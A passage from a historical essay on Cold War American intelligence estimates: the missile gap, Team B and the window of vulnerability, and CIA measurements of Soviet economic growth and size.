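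| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | 250 | Agreed with the main text |
| Actual | 91 | | |

### Satellites and a Soviet colonel

On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers. His targets had included Plesetsk and Yur'ya, two suspected ICBM sites in northern Russia. Stoertz thought that, had Powers returned, he might have brought back the first firm evidence of deployment. U-2 flights over the Soviet Union stopped, and the CIA's missile analysts did not expect a breakthrough soon.

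In August 1960 a satellite from Corona, a secret programme that Eisenhower had approved in 1958, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The pictures were less sharp but covered far more ground. A second successful mission in December photographed Plesetsk, and analysts began to learn from those pictures what a Soviet missile base looked like.

Another clue came from an accident. On 25 October 1960 Moscow radio announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed that an unusual number of aircraft were flying to Tyuratam and that testing there had stopped. Agents later reported an explosion that had killed or injured hundreds of people. By combining these reports with the tests of early 1961, the analysts worked out that a new type of ICBM had blown up on its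 first launch. This gave them a reason to think the Soviet Union might be waiting for a better missile.

The third source was Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the CIA and the British. At their first meetings, in April 1961, he told them the missile gap was a hoax. Khrushchev wanted people to believe he had a tremendous ICBM force, but it hardly existed. Penkovsky also warned that the Soviet Union would have many missiles eventually, because it could direct its whole economy to building them.

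The June 1961 estimate suggests that Penkovsky's report had a limited effect on its own. In a footnote apparently based on his information, senior Soviet officers are reported to have called claims of "hundreds" of ICBMs "idle talk". The agencies did lower their estimate, but only to 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961. A single agent could be mistaken, or the Soviet Union could be using him to mislead them.

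Corona photographs taken in June and July then showed two ICBM complexes and, more importantly, nothing at many of the suspected sites. The CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the joint estimate of 21 September, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers and projected little growth until the second half of 1962. The agencies now believed they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely deployment areas. They had also discovered that the bases resembled the pads at the test range, so they could be fairly sure of recognising a base. The photographs were the main new evidence between June and September, so they probably did more than Penkovsky to end the belief in a missile gap.

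Even the corrected figure was at least two and a half times the real one, but the new forecast for mid-1963 proved accurate. Analysts could now see bases under construction, and a base took 18 months to two years to complete. The Air Force still dissented, but in just over three months it had cut its own figure for mid-1961 from at least 120 launchers to about 50.

### British estimates

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares agreed assessments for ministers, estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately than American analysts did between 1957 and 1961. It worked from very similar raw intelligence, and in many cases from the same reports, so the difference must have come largely from the analysts' assumptions. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to want the means of attacking the United States in place as soon as possible. British analysts were less inclined to treat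 a tested missile as proof of a large and urgent programme.

For most of the same period, British estimates of Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles, the ones that threatened Britain, were relatively poor, so the British were not better at judging Soviet missiles in general. Both intelligence services were also slow to revise their views. This caution helped the British when their first view was roughly right but hurt them when it was not.

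British officers had no large ICBM programme of their own to defend, so they had less to gain than the US Air Force from a high estimate of Soviet ICBMs. This may have helped their ICBM estimates, but it does not explain their errors on shorter-range missiles.

### The dispute in Washington

Congress and the public mainly heard the alarming figures. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build rather than what it could build. Symington accused the administration of altering the intelligence to balance the budget.

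Stoertz said this misrepresented what the estimators had done. They had dropped the assumption of a crash programme because they had seen few tests and had learned how much work a missile base required. But Gates had described the change as a switch from a worst-case estimate to a prediction, and critics could reasonably ask why the country should plan for anything less than the worst. The State Department's intelligence chief raised the same point in June 1961, when he wanted the estimate to include the largest force the Soviet Union could possibly have, which he put at 200 launchers.

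Secrecy also misled people who had access to classified material. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, which worked for the Air Force, stopped receiving the national estimates after 1958 and saw only Air Force figures. They tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 or 250 missiles and thought this was cautious, unaware that other agencies were predicting as few as 50. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND analyst, argued in "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (1959), an influential article in *Foreign Affairs*, that American bombers might not survive a surprise attack. His argument did not require a Soviet lead in numbers, but the danger was much less urgent if the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles.

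Eisenhower was not persuaded. He had asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and learned how much of the estimate had relied on a second factory that did not exist. As with the bomber gap, he could not explain his confidence without revealing the U-2.

Senator John F. Kennedy made the missile gap part of his 1960 presidential campaign. He won the popular vote by about 0.2 percentage points, so almost any issue might have decided the election, but nobody can show that this one did. In February 1961 his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he had found no gap, and the White House disowned the remark.

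### Khrushchev's bluff and the Berlin crisis

Khrushchev had used his supposed missile strength to pressure the West over Berlin. In June 1961 he renewed his demand that Western troops leave West Berlin and set a year-end deadline. Bird and Bird write that the corrected estimate exposed his deception just as the crisis was nearing its peak.

On 21 October the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States could do as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. This showed Soviet leaders that Washington knew how weak they were. But Khrushchev had withdrawn his deadline four days earlier, so the speech cannot have been the reason. Khrushchev may already have known that his bluff had failed, since on 25 September the columnist Joseph Alsop had published the main finding of that month's estimate. The Berlin Wall, which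 East Germany began building in August, had also made the crisis less urgent for him by stopping the flight of refugees to the West.

The clearest effect of exposure may have come in 1962, when Khrushchev sent medium- and intermediate-range missiles to Cuba. He had far more of these than ICBMs, and from Cuba they could reach the United States. Many historians think he wanted a quick way to offset the American lead, which he could no longer hide, although he also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion. If they are right, correcting the American error contributed to the Cuban missile crisis.

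### The American missile build-up

The American response began before the agencies had made most of their forecasts. According to Bird and Bird, the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and to spend more on science and student aid. Much of this was a reaction to real events, Sputnik and the Soviet ICBM test. The Atlas, the Titan and the submarine-launched Polaris were in development before Sputnik. The United States put its first ICBMs into service in 1959, and by 1961 it was ahead.

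Kennedy still enlarged the programme. Eisenhower's last budget plans had provided for about 540 of the new solid-fuelled Minuteman ICBMs and 19 Polaris submarines. In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for ten more submarines and twice the capacity to produce Minutemen. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen, 54 Titans and 41 submarines carrying 656 missiles. This was about 460 Minutemen and 22 submarines with 352 missiles more than Eisenhower had planned, or roughly 800 extra missiles. The intelligence error probably caused only part of this increase, because Eisenhower's plans covered only the next few years and a later budget might have added to them.

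The United States might well have built most of this force anyway. The Air Force had wanted thousands of ICBMs whatever the Soviet Union did. Kennedy and McNamara made many of their decisions after September 1961, when they knew there was no gap. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) attributes much of the force's final size to bargaining with the services and Congress. Some White House advisers thought a much smaller force would be enough, but McNamara reportedly told Kennedy that about 1,000 Minutemen was the smallest number he could propose to Congress.

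But Congress and the services had heard for four years that the country was falling behind, which helps explain why McNamara thought he could not ask for fewer missiles. Kennedy had also promised to close the gap, and made his first increases in March 1961, six months before the agencies withdrew the high estimates.

In a 1967 speech, McNamara blamed poor information, saying that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about the forces the Soviet Union was planning. The September 1961 estimate gave little guidance on those future forces. The agencies offered no figure beyond mid-1963 and thought that the Soviet Union could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year after that. Minutemen ordered in 1961 would enter service in the middle of the decade, so McNamara had to plan for a future Soviet force, which satellites could not photograph.

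The error therefore seems to have made the American build-up larger and faster, but not to have caused it. Khrushchev's boasts gained him little in Berlin, and they helped Kennedy's supporters argue for a force that left the Soviet Union further behind until it began a much larger missile programme in the mid-1960s.

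## Underestimated Soviet missiles and Team B, 1962–1976

American intelligence agencies overestimated the Soviet ICBM force until 1961, then underestimated it for most of the 1960s. In October 1963 they forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1969. It had 858 by then and 1,371 a year later, more than the United States had. Critics concluded that the CIA's analysts had misunderstood what Soviet leaders wanted, and in 1976 the agency's director let a group of these critics, known as Team B, write a rival estimate.

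### The forecasts of the 1960s

Satellites let analysts largely determine the size of the existing Soviet force and count silos under construction, so their figures for the current year and the next one or two were generally accurate. Garthoff compares their longer forecasts with the forces the Soviet Union later had and finds the forecasts much too low.

| Estimate | ICBM launchers forecast | Actual launchers |
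|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The Soviet force stopped at about 1,600 because of SALT I, the 1972 agreement that froze the number of missile launchers on each side. Without it, the later forecasts might have been even further off.

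In 1964 the agencies stated unanimously that they did not expect the Soviet Union to try to match the United States in total number of missiles and bombers, and they repeated this for four years. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1963), the previous year's estimate, gives the reasoning. Soviet missile deployment had paused in 1962, space and missile defence were competing for the same money and skilled workers, and Khrushchev seemed increasingly keen to spend on the civilian economy. The agencies therefore expected a "moderate pace".

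U.S. intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union might introduce a smaller ICBM in protected silos in 1966 or 1967, and the SS-11 entered service in 1966. But their high forecast allowed for little more than 200 launchers of a new type, and the Soviet Union eventually built 1,030 launchers for the SS-11 alone.

The 1964 estimate is dated 8 October, six days before Khrushchev's colleagues removed him. The analysts could not have known that his successors would be more generous to the armed forces. But the agencies kept their forecasts low for several more years, even as satellites showed more and more silos. They assumed that Soviet leaders shared an American theory of deterrence and wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent", for which a few hundred protected missiles would be enough. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also said it wanted a deterrent, yet was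 deploying more than 1,000 ICBMs.

According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, Johnson administration officials and the intelligence agencies themselves began to see these estimates as a problem in the mid-1960s. The CIA's estimating office usually pressed for consensus, which may have made it harder for a higher forecast to be considered.

### Wohlstetter's count

Albert Wohlstetter, a former RAND analyst, brought the errors to public attention in 1974. Many supporters of arms control believed that Washington always overestimated Soviet forces, built too many weapons in response and so drove Moscow to build more. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) tested the claim about overestimates using 51 newly declassified predictions from the annual statements of American defense secretaries between 1962 and 1972. He left out short-term predictions that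 only counted launchers already under construction.

| Soviet weapon | Predictions | Midpoint too high | High end too high | Average midpoint as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| All | 51 | 2 | 9 | – |

These percentages understate the error, because much of each future force already existed when the secretary made his prediction. Suppose the Soviet Union has 900 launchers built or under construction, the forecast is 1,000 and the outcome is 1,200. The forecast is 83 per cent of the total, but it includes only 100 of the 300 additional launchers. Wohlstetter compared the predicted increases with the actual ones and found that the midpoint of the forecasts averaged a third of the actual growth for ICBMs and a little under half for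 submarine missiles. He also found no sign that the forecasters had learned from their earlier mistakes.

Wohlstetter thought that officials err in both directions and that neither error has a fixed effect on spending. In a second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"* (Wohlstetter 1974), he gave an example of each. As defense secretary, McNamara had decided against a full missile defence of American cities because he expected the Soviet Union to overwhelm it with more missiles, so a high estimate led him to do less. The United States had spent heavily on air defence in the 1950s partly because planners thought Soviet ICBMs were far off, so in that case a low estimate raised spending. Wohlstetter also argued that American spending on strategic forces had fallen since 1961, which is hard to reconcile with a race.

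Critics questioned Wohlstetter's choice of estimates. He had used the defence secretaries' statements rather than National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) because the statements contained precise numbers and officials used them to justify programmes. McNamara had also said that the top of his range was above the highest national estimate. For ICBMs the choice made little difference, since the NIEs were too low as well.

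Wohlstetter's choice of years and weapons mattered more. By starting in 1962, he left out the bomber and missile gaps. A writer in The New York Review of Books answered that the Soviet threat had seldom exceeded the estimated worst case over twenty years. That is wrong for ICBMs in the 1960s, when Soviet numbers repeatedly exceeded the top of the estimated range, but it fits the 1950s much better. Wohlstetter also counted only offensive weapons. In the late 1960s, NIEs forecast as many as 7,000 Soviet launchers for anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads. The Soviet Union instead accepted a treaty that eventually limited it to 100. This overestimate probably did affect American forces, because the United States was putting several warheads on each missile partly to get through Soviet defences.

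The 51 predictions came from about ten annual statements, and many rested on the same belief about Soviet aims, so they were also not independent tests.

Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, argued in 1975 that the United States and the Soviet Union were "apes on a treadmill", copying each other's programmes for an advantage that neither could use. He did not dispute Wohlstetter's figures, and they could not refute his argument, because a country can copy a rival's weapons even while underestimating how many the rival will build. His grandson's account, *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke 2019), describes the elder Warnke's proposal that the United States suspend some of its programmes and wait to see whether Moscow responded. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, has since updated Wohlstetter's work in a study directed at critics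 who say that new American weapons provoke other countries to build their own.

*The Track Record in Strategic Estimating*, the agencies' internal review of early 1976, found that the NIEs of 1966–75 had generally identified and described new Soviet weapons well, but had underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy and how determined it was to build up its forces. The finding of underestimation gave official support to the critics' main complaint.

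### A competing estimate

In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of private citizens, several of whom thought the NIEs complacent, proposed that outsiders write a separate estimate. William Colby, the director of the CIA, rejected the idea, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, accepted it in 1976. Three outside panels studied missile accuracy, air defence and Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" usually means the panel on objectives.

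Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired the panel. The other members included Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the political scientist William Van Cleave, Thomas Wolfe of RAND and the retired Air Force general John Vogt. Its advisers included Paul Nitze, the main author of NSC 68, and Paul Wolfowitz, then an arms-control official. The organisers deliberately chose people who took a pessimistic view of Soviet aims.

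The panel was also asked only whether the estimates were too low, and no panel was asked to argue that they were too high. According to the report's introduction, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), the members were to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than the NIEs allowed. They concentrated on what the Russians wanted to achieve and did not try to assess how likely the Russians were to succeed.

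Team B worked through the summer and autumn of 1976 with the same secret information as the regular estimators, who were drafting that year's NIE. Garthoff writes that the exercise ended without a full confrontation between the two sides. Someone soon leaked Team B's main conclusions to the press.

### Team B's claims and the later evidence

Garthoff checked the report against what the agencies later learned and found virtually all of its criticisms of the NIE to be wrong.

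| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | 500 aircraft by 1984 | 235 aircraft |
| SS-18 and SS-19 missiles | Accurate enough to threaten American silos | Less accurate than Team B thought |
| Submarine detection | A new method might exist undetected | The feared threat did not arise |
| Missile defence | The Soviet Union would field a mobile ABM system | It did not |
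| SS-20 missile | Might be upgraded to an ICBM | None were |
| Economic limits | None visible on strategic forces | Growth in military spending had just slowed and stayed low for nine years |

The dispute over the Backfire also concerned the bomber's range. Team B, like the Air Force, thought it could attack the United States, while the CIA considered it a medium bomber for Europe and Asia. The Soviet Union trained Backfire crews and chose their bases for missions in Europe and Asia. American analysts had made a similar mistake in the 1950s, when they expected a large tanker fleet to give the Badger, an earlier medium bomber, the range to attack the United States.

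Team B worried that the Soviet Union might have developed a way to find submarines other than by sound. American intelligence had found no evidence of one, and Team B took this as ominous. By that reasoning, almost any imagined weapon could count as a threat.

Team B's central claim about Soviet intentions was that within ten years Soviet leaders might well expect enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly, and to win if the West resisted. Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was offering large cuts in nuclear weapons, though his policy does not show what Leonid Brezhnev, the leader in 1976, had believed. Better evidence comes from 1981, when Soviet intelligence began an unprecedented alert for a surprise NATO nuclear attack. Leaders confident of their superiority would hardly have ordered it. *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), a Pentagon-sponsored study by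 the BDM Corporation based largely on interviews with former Soviet officers and officials, likewise concluded that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much nuclear weapons deterred Moscow.

### The case for Team B

Team B's defenders argue that, even where it was wrong about weapons, it correctly saw that CIA analysts were misreading Soviet thinking. Pipes held that the analysts, many of them trained in science or economics, assumed Soviet generals shared the American belief that nobody could win a nuclear war. Steven Rosen, a Harvard political scientist who commented on Garthoff's paper, conceded that some of Team B's projections were wrong. But he thought the exercise had forced analysts to recognise that Soviet leaders saw nuclear weapons differently and considered superiority "worth spending a lot of money" on.

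The forecasts of the 1960s support this criticism, but by 1976 it was out of date. The agencies had accepted in 1969 that the Soviet Union wanted at least rough parity, and in 1974 that it would probably seek some advantage if it could. The NIE written alongside Team B's report stated that Soviet leaders were trying to be better placed than the United States if a nuclear war came. Whether Soviet leaders thought they could win such a war remained in dispute.

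Garthoff is not a neutral judge, because he had helped negotiate SALT I, part of the policy of détente that many of Team B's supporters opposed. His comparisons of numbers do not depend on his politics, but his politics may have influenced his verdict on Soviet intentions. Richard Betts, who also commented on the paper, thought it was a sound idea to set opposing assumptions against each other, and regretted that the two sides never fully debated theirs.

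### Whether analysts overcorrect

Wohlstetter suggested that a forecasting error encourages "a swing to the opposite extreme" once it becomes public. He thought the missile gap had been a reaction to an earlier underestimate of how soon the Soviet Union could test an ICBM.

The Air Force's forecasts fit his idea well. In June 1961 it predicted that the Soviet Union could have 1,450 ICBMs by mid-1966. Three years later, after the embarrassment of the missile gap, it dissented with a forecast of only 600 to 900 by 1970. Estimates of missile accuracy also swung, from too low in the early 1970s to too high between 1977 and 1980. Garthoff thinks overcompensation may have been part of the reason.

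But there are other explanations for each swing. The low forecasts of the 1960s followed from a theory of what deterrence required. The high accuracy figures followed Soviet tests in late 1977 and early 1978 that had gone better than analysts expected, and Garthoff denies that Team B's arguments influenced the figures. Politicians applied pressure too. In 1969 Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, had an aide object to a draft NIE's judgment that the Soviet Union could not expect to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. The CIA's director removed the passage, and the State Department restored it as a dissent.

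Every annual NIE from 1974 to 1986 overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. CIA analysts noticed the problem in 1982. The forecast for each weapon looked reasonable on its own, but building all of them would have required a huge increase in Soviet spending. The analysts could not tell which programmes to cut from the forecasts, and in 1986 the NIE's editors rejected a footnote explaining the difficulty. Fear of repeating the underestimates of the 1960s might explain why the overestimates began, but it hardly explains why they continued for more than a decade.

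### The window of vulnerability

By the late 1970s many American officials feared that Soviet ICBMs could destroy most of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles in their silos. They called the coming years of danger a "window of vulnerability". The fear depended on accuracy. In a standard approximation, the chance that one warhead destroys a silo is:

P = 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²)

Here r is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and c is the radius within which half the warheads land. If r is one and a half times c, a warhead has a 79 per cent chance of destroying the silo. If the missiles are less accurate, so that c is 50 per cent larger, the chance drops to 50 per cent. An attacker sending two warheads against each of 1,000 silos would leave about 44 missiles intact in the first case and 250 in the second, even if every warhead worked.

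In 1973 the agencies expected a serious threat to Minuteman by 1982. In 1978, using the mistaken accuracy figures, they brought the date forward to 1980–81. Warhead forecasts were also too high. The Russian arms researcher Pavel Podvig reports in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that some projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. Its entire strategic force, including submarines and bombers, had only 10,700 warheads in 1990. The agencies corrected the accuracy figures in an early 1984 estimate, and in the next one they postponed the expected threat to the early 1990s.

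Even if its Minuteman missiles were vulnerable, the United States could still have retaliated with submarines and bombers. The agencies said so in 1973, as did a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft in 1983. The government still built the MX, a large new ICBM that the Air Force had wanted since the early 1970s. President Carter planned to move 200 of them among thousands of shelters so that the Soviets would not know where to aim. Under President Reagan, the Air Force put 50 into existing Minuteman silos, where they were no safer than the missiles they replaced. Minuteman's vulnerability had helped win support for the MX, but it cannot have been the only reason for building it.

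### SALT II and military spending

Team B influenced policy mostly through its members. Pipes, Nitze and others belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, a lobby founded in 1976 that campaigned against SALT II, the follow-on treaty that Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979. They argued that the treaty would leave the Soviet Union able to destroy America's ICBMs. Other setbacks also hurt the treaty, including the discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba and the loss of American monitoring stations in Iran. The immediate cause of its failure was the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which led Carter in January 1980 to ask the Senate to set it aside.

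Both governments broadly kept to its limits until 1986, but American analysts assumed the limits no longer applied and raised their forecasts of Soviet warheads. In every year from 1978 to 1985, even the low end of their range was too high.

American military spending rose from about $116 billion in 1979 to about $253 billion in 1985, or from roughly 4.5 to 6 per cent of national output. Much of the dollar increase was inflation. Fear of Soviet missiles helped build support for higher spending, as did the CIA's decision in 1976 to roughly double its estimate of the share of Soviet output going to the armed forces. But Carter had agreed with NATO allies to raise spending before the alarm peaked, and he planned larger increases after the Iranian hostage crisis and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Reagan won the 1980 election promising still more. Most of the money went to conventional forces,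 pay and maintenance, and the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs gave little reason to spend more on these. The mistaken estimates therefore probably affected the choice of nuclear weapons more than the size of the whole budget.

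## CIA estimates of the Soviet economy

The CIA estimated the Soviet military burden, the share of output that went to the armed forces, as part of its effort to measure the whole Soviet economy. Soviet statistics were scarce and often inflated, so from the 1950s the agency built its own accounts. By the time the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, critics were saying that these accounts had made a failing economy look strong.

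The CIA's critics and defenders were often discussing different numbers. The agency estimated how fast the Soviet economy was growing, how large it was compared with the American one, and how much of it the military used. It could be right about one of these and wrong about another.

### Building the accounts

CIA analysts collected production figures from Soviet handbooks, economic journals and newspapers, following methods that the economist Abram Bergson and his colleagues had developed at Columbia, Harvard and RAND. They first tried to measure growth in gross national product (GNP), a country's total output, by adding up spending and correcting it for price changes. Noren writes in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* that this attempt mostly failed. The analysts then estimated growth in industry, agriculture, transport and other sectors separately and combined the results.

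To combine the sectors into one measure of output, the CIA's analysts had to decide how much weight to give each one. Soviet prices were a poor guide because planners set them, and they could be far above or below the cost of production. Heavy taxes raised the price of vodka, for instance, while subsidies held down the price of meat. The analysts therefore adjusted prices to factor cost, the cost of the labour, capital and other resources used to make each product. The weights affect the estimated growth rate. If industry grows by 6 per cent and agriculture by 2 per cent, their combined output grows by 4.4 per cent when industry has a weight of 60 per cent, but by only 4 per cent when the two have equal weights.

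To compare the Soviet economy with the American one, analysts also had to work out separate rouble-dollar ratios for machinery, construction, consumer goods and other categories. The CIA bought some Soviet goods and asked American manufacturers of similar products to appraise them. It then valued both economies once in roubles and once in dollars, and usually quoted the geometric mean of the two resulting Soviet-American ratios. These two ratios could differ widely, as they did in the CIA's comparison for 1955.

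| Soviet Union as a share of the United States, 1955 | In roubles | In dollars | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 21% | 39% | 29% |
| Investment | 49% | 68% | 58% |
| Defence | 75% | 94% | 84% |
| GNP | 27% | 53% | 38% |

This spread between the dollar and rouble comparisons is the index-number problem, and better evidence could not have removed it. Noren, a former CIA economist, explains that the dollar comparison roughly shows how well each country could produce the Soviet mix of goods, while the rouble comparison roughly shows how well each could produce the American mix.

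### The growth rate

In December 1954 the CIA projected that Soviet GNP would grow by 4.2 or 5.2 per cent a year until 1975. The higher rate assumed that Soviet leaders would hold back consumption to invest more. Over 22 years, the economy would grow to about two and a half times its original size at the lower rate and three times at the higher. In 1982 the agency estimated that actual growth had been 5.1 per cent a year. The higher projection was close to that estimate, which is a good result for a forecast of that length, but both figures came from the CIA, so comparing them would not reveal an error they shared.

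The forecasts of the late 1950s were less successful. Allen Dulles told Congress in 1959 that Soviet industry was forecast to grow by 8 or 9 per cent a year for the next decade. He warned that the gap between the two economies would be "dangerously narrowed" by 1970 unless American industry grew faster.

In January 1964 the CIA announced that Soviet growth had fallen from between 6 and 10 per cent in the 1950s to less than 2.5 per cent in 1962 and 1963. President Johnson sent a delegation to brief the European allies. The agency also held a press conference, where reporters seemed more interested in why it was going public than in the figures. Bad harvests caused part of the fall, and growth later recovered somewhat, but it never returned to its 1950s rates.

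| Period | Average annual growth of Soviet GNP, CIA estimates |
|---|---|
| Late 1950s | About 6.5% |
| Early 1960s | About 4.5% |
| 1966–75 | 4.0% |
| 1976–80 | 2.3% |
| 1981–84 | 2.2% |

The first two figures come from a 1967 study cited in Trachtenberg's *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018). The others come from a 1987 assessment quoted in Berkowitz and Richelson's *The CIA Vindicated*.

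The agency at first blamed military spending for the slowdown. By 1970 its analysts had largely dropped this explanation, because the military had taken a larger share of output in the early 1950s, when the economy was growing quickly. They concentrated instead on productivity. In the model they usually used, a 1 per cent increase in labour might raise output by 0.75 per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in capital by 0.25 per cent. Growth in output is then:

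gY = 0.75gL + 0.25gK + gA

Here gL and gK are the growth rates of labour and capital, and gA is productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The 1967 study found that productivity growth fell from 2.8 per cent a year in the late 1950s to 0.6 per cent in the early 1960s.

Bergson had once thought that Soviet leaders could keep growth high by investing more, but he came to see why this would not work for long. If a country invests a constant share of its output, its capital stock eventually grows at the same rate as output. Setting gK equal to gY gives:

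gY = gL + gA/0.75

If the workforce grew by 1 per cent a year, productivity growth of 2.8 per cent would support long-run economic growth of about 4.7 per cent, but productivity growth of 0.6 per cent would support only 1.8 per cent. To grow faster, the Soviet Union would have had to keep raising the share of output it invested, leaving a smaller share for consumers or the military.

This gave analysts a reason to expect the slowdown to last. In 1979 the CIA projected growth of 2.5 per cent a year for 1981–85, and in 1982 it lowered its projection for the decade to less than 2 per cent. Its best-known error of these years made the Soviet economy look weaker than it was. In March 1977 it forecast that Soviet oil production would peak by the early 1980s at the latest, at no more than 600 million tons a year, and then fall sharply. Production reached 616 million tons in 1983 and 624 million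 in 1987 and 1988. The analysts had identified real problems in the oilfields but underestimated Soviet reserves and how quickly Moscow would move resources to Siberia.

Angus Maddison, an authority on historical national accounts, called the CIA's growth figures "the best documented and most reasonable estimates we have". Charles Wolf, an economist at RAND, thought they were at least two percentage points a year too high. If Wolf was right, the Soviet economy had almost stopped growing by the late 1970s.

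### The overtaking date in American textbooks

Khrushchev repeatedly predicted that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in output per person by about 1970. John F. Kennedy took the challenge seriously. In his first presidential debate with Richard Nixon in 1960, he put Soviet output at 44 per cent of American output and said he did not want it to reach 60, 70 or 80 per cent.

After 1964 the CIA stopped describing the Soviet Union as catching up quickly, but some economics textbooks took much longer to change. In *Soviet Growth and American Textbooks* (2011), the economists David Levy and Sandra Peart trace the forecast that the Soviet Union would catch up through successive editions of Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, the best-selling American textbook of the period. In the 1961 edition Samuelson put Soviet output at about half the American level and showed it overtaking between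 1984 and 1997. By the 1980 edition he had moved the dates to between 2002 and 2012.

In both editions, the earliest date for the Soviet economy to catch up was a little over twenty years away, which required Soviet growth to stay about three percentage points a year above American growth. That was conceivable in 1961, but by 1980 the CIA's figures showed the Soviet economy falling further behind. Checking the old forecast would have shown that the gap had hardly closed in two decades. But each edition started again from the present, so the forecast looked as plausible as before.

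### The size of the economy

The CIA's estimates of the Soviet economy's size relative to the American economy changed as the agency revised its price ratios. In 1970 it estimated that Soviet GNP in 1969 was about 51 per cent of American GNP. In 1979 it published a figure of 60 per cent for 1976, based on a wider sample of goods. A 1984 paper gave 49 per cent for 1960, a high of 58 per cent for 1975 and 55 per cent for 1983.

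These figures are all geometric means of the rouble and dollar ratios. MacEachin, in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*, concedes that the agency published a single figure of nearly 60 per cent when the two ratios were more than 25 percentage points apart. With a 25-point spread, a mean of 55 per cent implies about 44 per cent in roubles and 69 per cent in dollars. Readers who saw only the mean would not have known how uncertain the comparison was.

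| Estimate | Soviet output as a share of American output |
|---|---|
| CIA, 1984 | 58% in 1975, 55% in 1983 |
| Maddison, 2009 | About 45% at its peak, around 1975 |
| Noren's lower limit | 40%, where the CIA had 50% |
| Wolf | No more than 30% |
| Senator Moynihan's criticism | About a third of the CIA's figure |

Wolf and Henry Rowen, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, edited *The Impoverished Superpower* (1990), a collection of essays by critics of the CIA's figures. Several Soviet and Russian economists also arrived at much lower ratios, though other economists have criticised their methods. V. M. Kudrov, a leading Soviet expert on the American economy, disagreed with them and thought the CIA had done a good job.

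The main reason to think the CIA's ratio was too high is that Soviet goods were often worse than the American goods analysts matched them with. Suppose a Soviet refrigerator breaks down so often that an American would pay only $100 for it. If an analyst matches it with a reliable American model that costs $200, each Soviet refrigerator counts for twice its value. GNP also includes goods that sit unsold in warehouses because nobody wants them. Soviet factories also had an incentive to make low-quality goods. Planners measured glass output by area, so factories made thinner glass, and more of it broke.

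The CIA knew that its comparisons with the United States could overstate Soviet living standards. In 1967 one of its analysts, Gertrude Schroeder, went shopping dressed as a Soviet citizen while on temporary assignment in Moscow. Long (2018), in *Rubles, Dollars, and Power*, quotes her conclusion that the agency's comparisons favoured Soviet consumers far more than she had thought. The agency had already lowered some of its ratios to account for the poor quality of Soviet durable goods. In later papers its analysts called their estimates an upper bound because they had made no allowance for the convenience, variety and availability of goods in American shops.

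They did not know how much more to deduct. Anders Åslund, a Swedish economist who contributed to Rowen and Wolf's book, thought a specialist had to choose between a figure that was defensible but too high and one that was more realistic but partly subjective. In 1989 the CIA checked its estimates another way, by predicting Soviet GNP per person from physical indicators. The result for 1980 was $5,360, close to the $5,600 from its price comparisons. But a count of physical goods can also miss poor quality, so the agreement does not prove that the estimates were right.

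Poor quality affects estimates of size more than estimates of growth. If Soviet refrigerators are always worth half what analysts think, their estimate of Soviet output relative to American output is too high, but their estimate of growth is right. Estimated growth is too high only if quality is getting worse, or if factories raise prices by passing off old products as new without analysts noticing. This is one reason Maddison could accept the CIA's growth rates and still give a lower figure for the size of the economy.

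### The military burden

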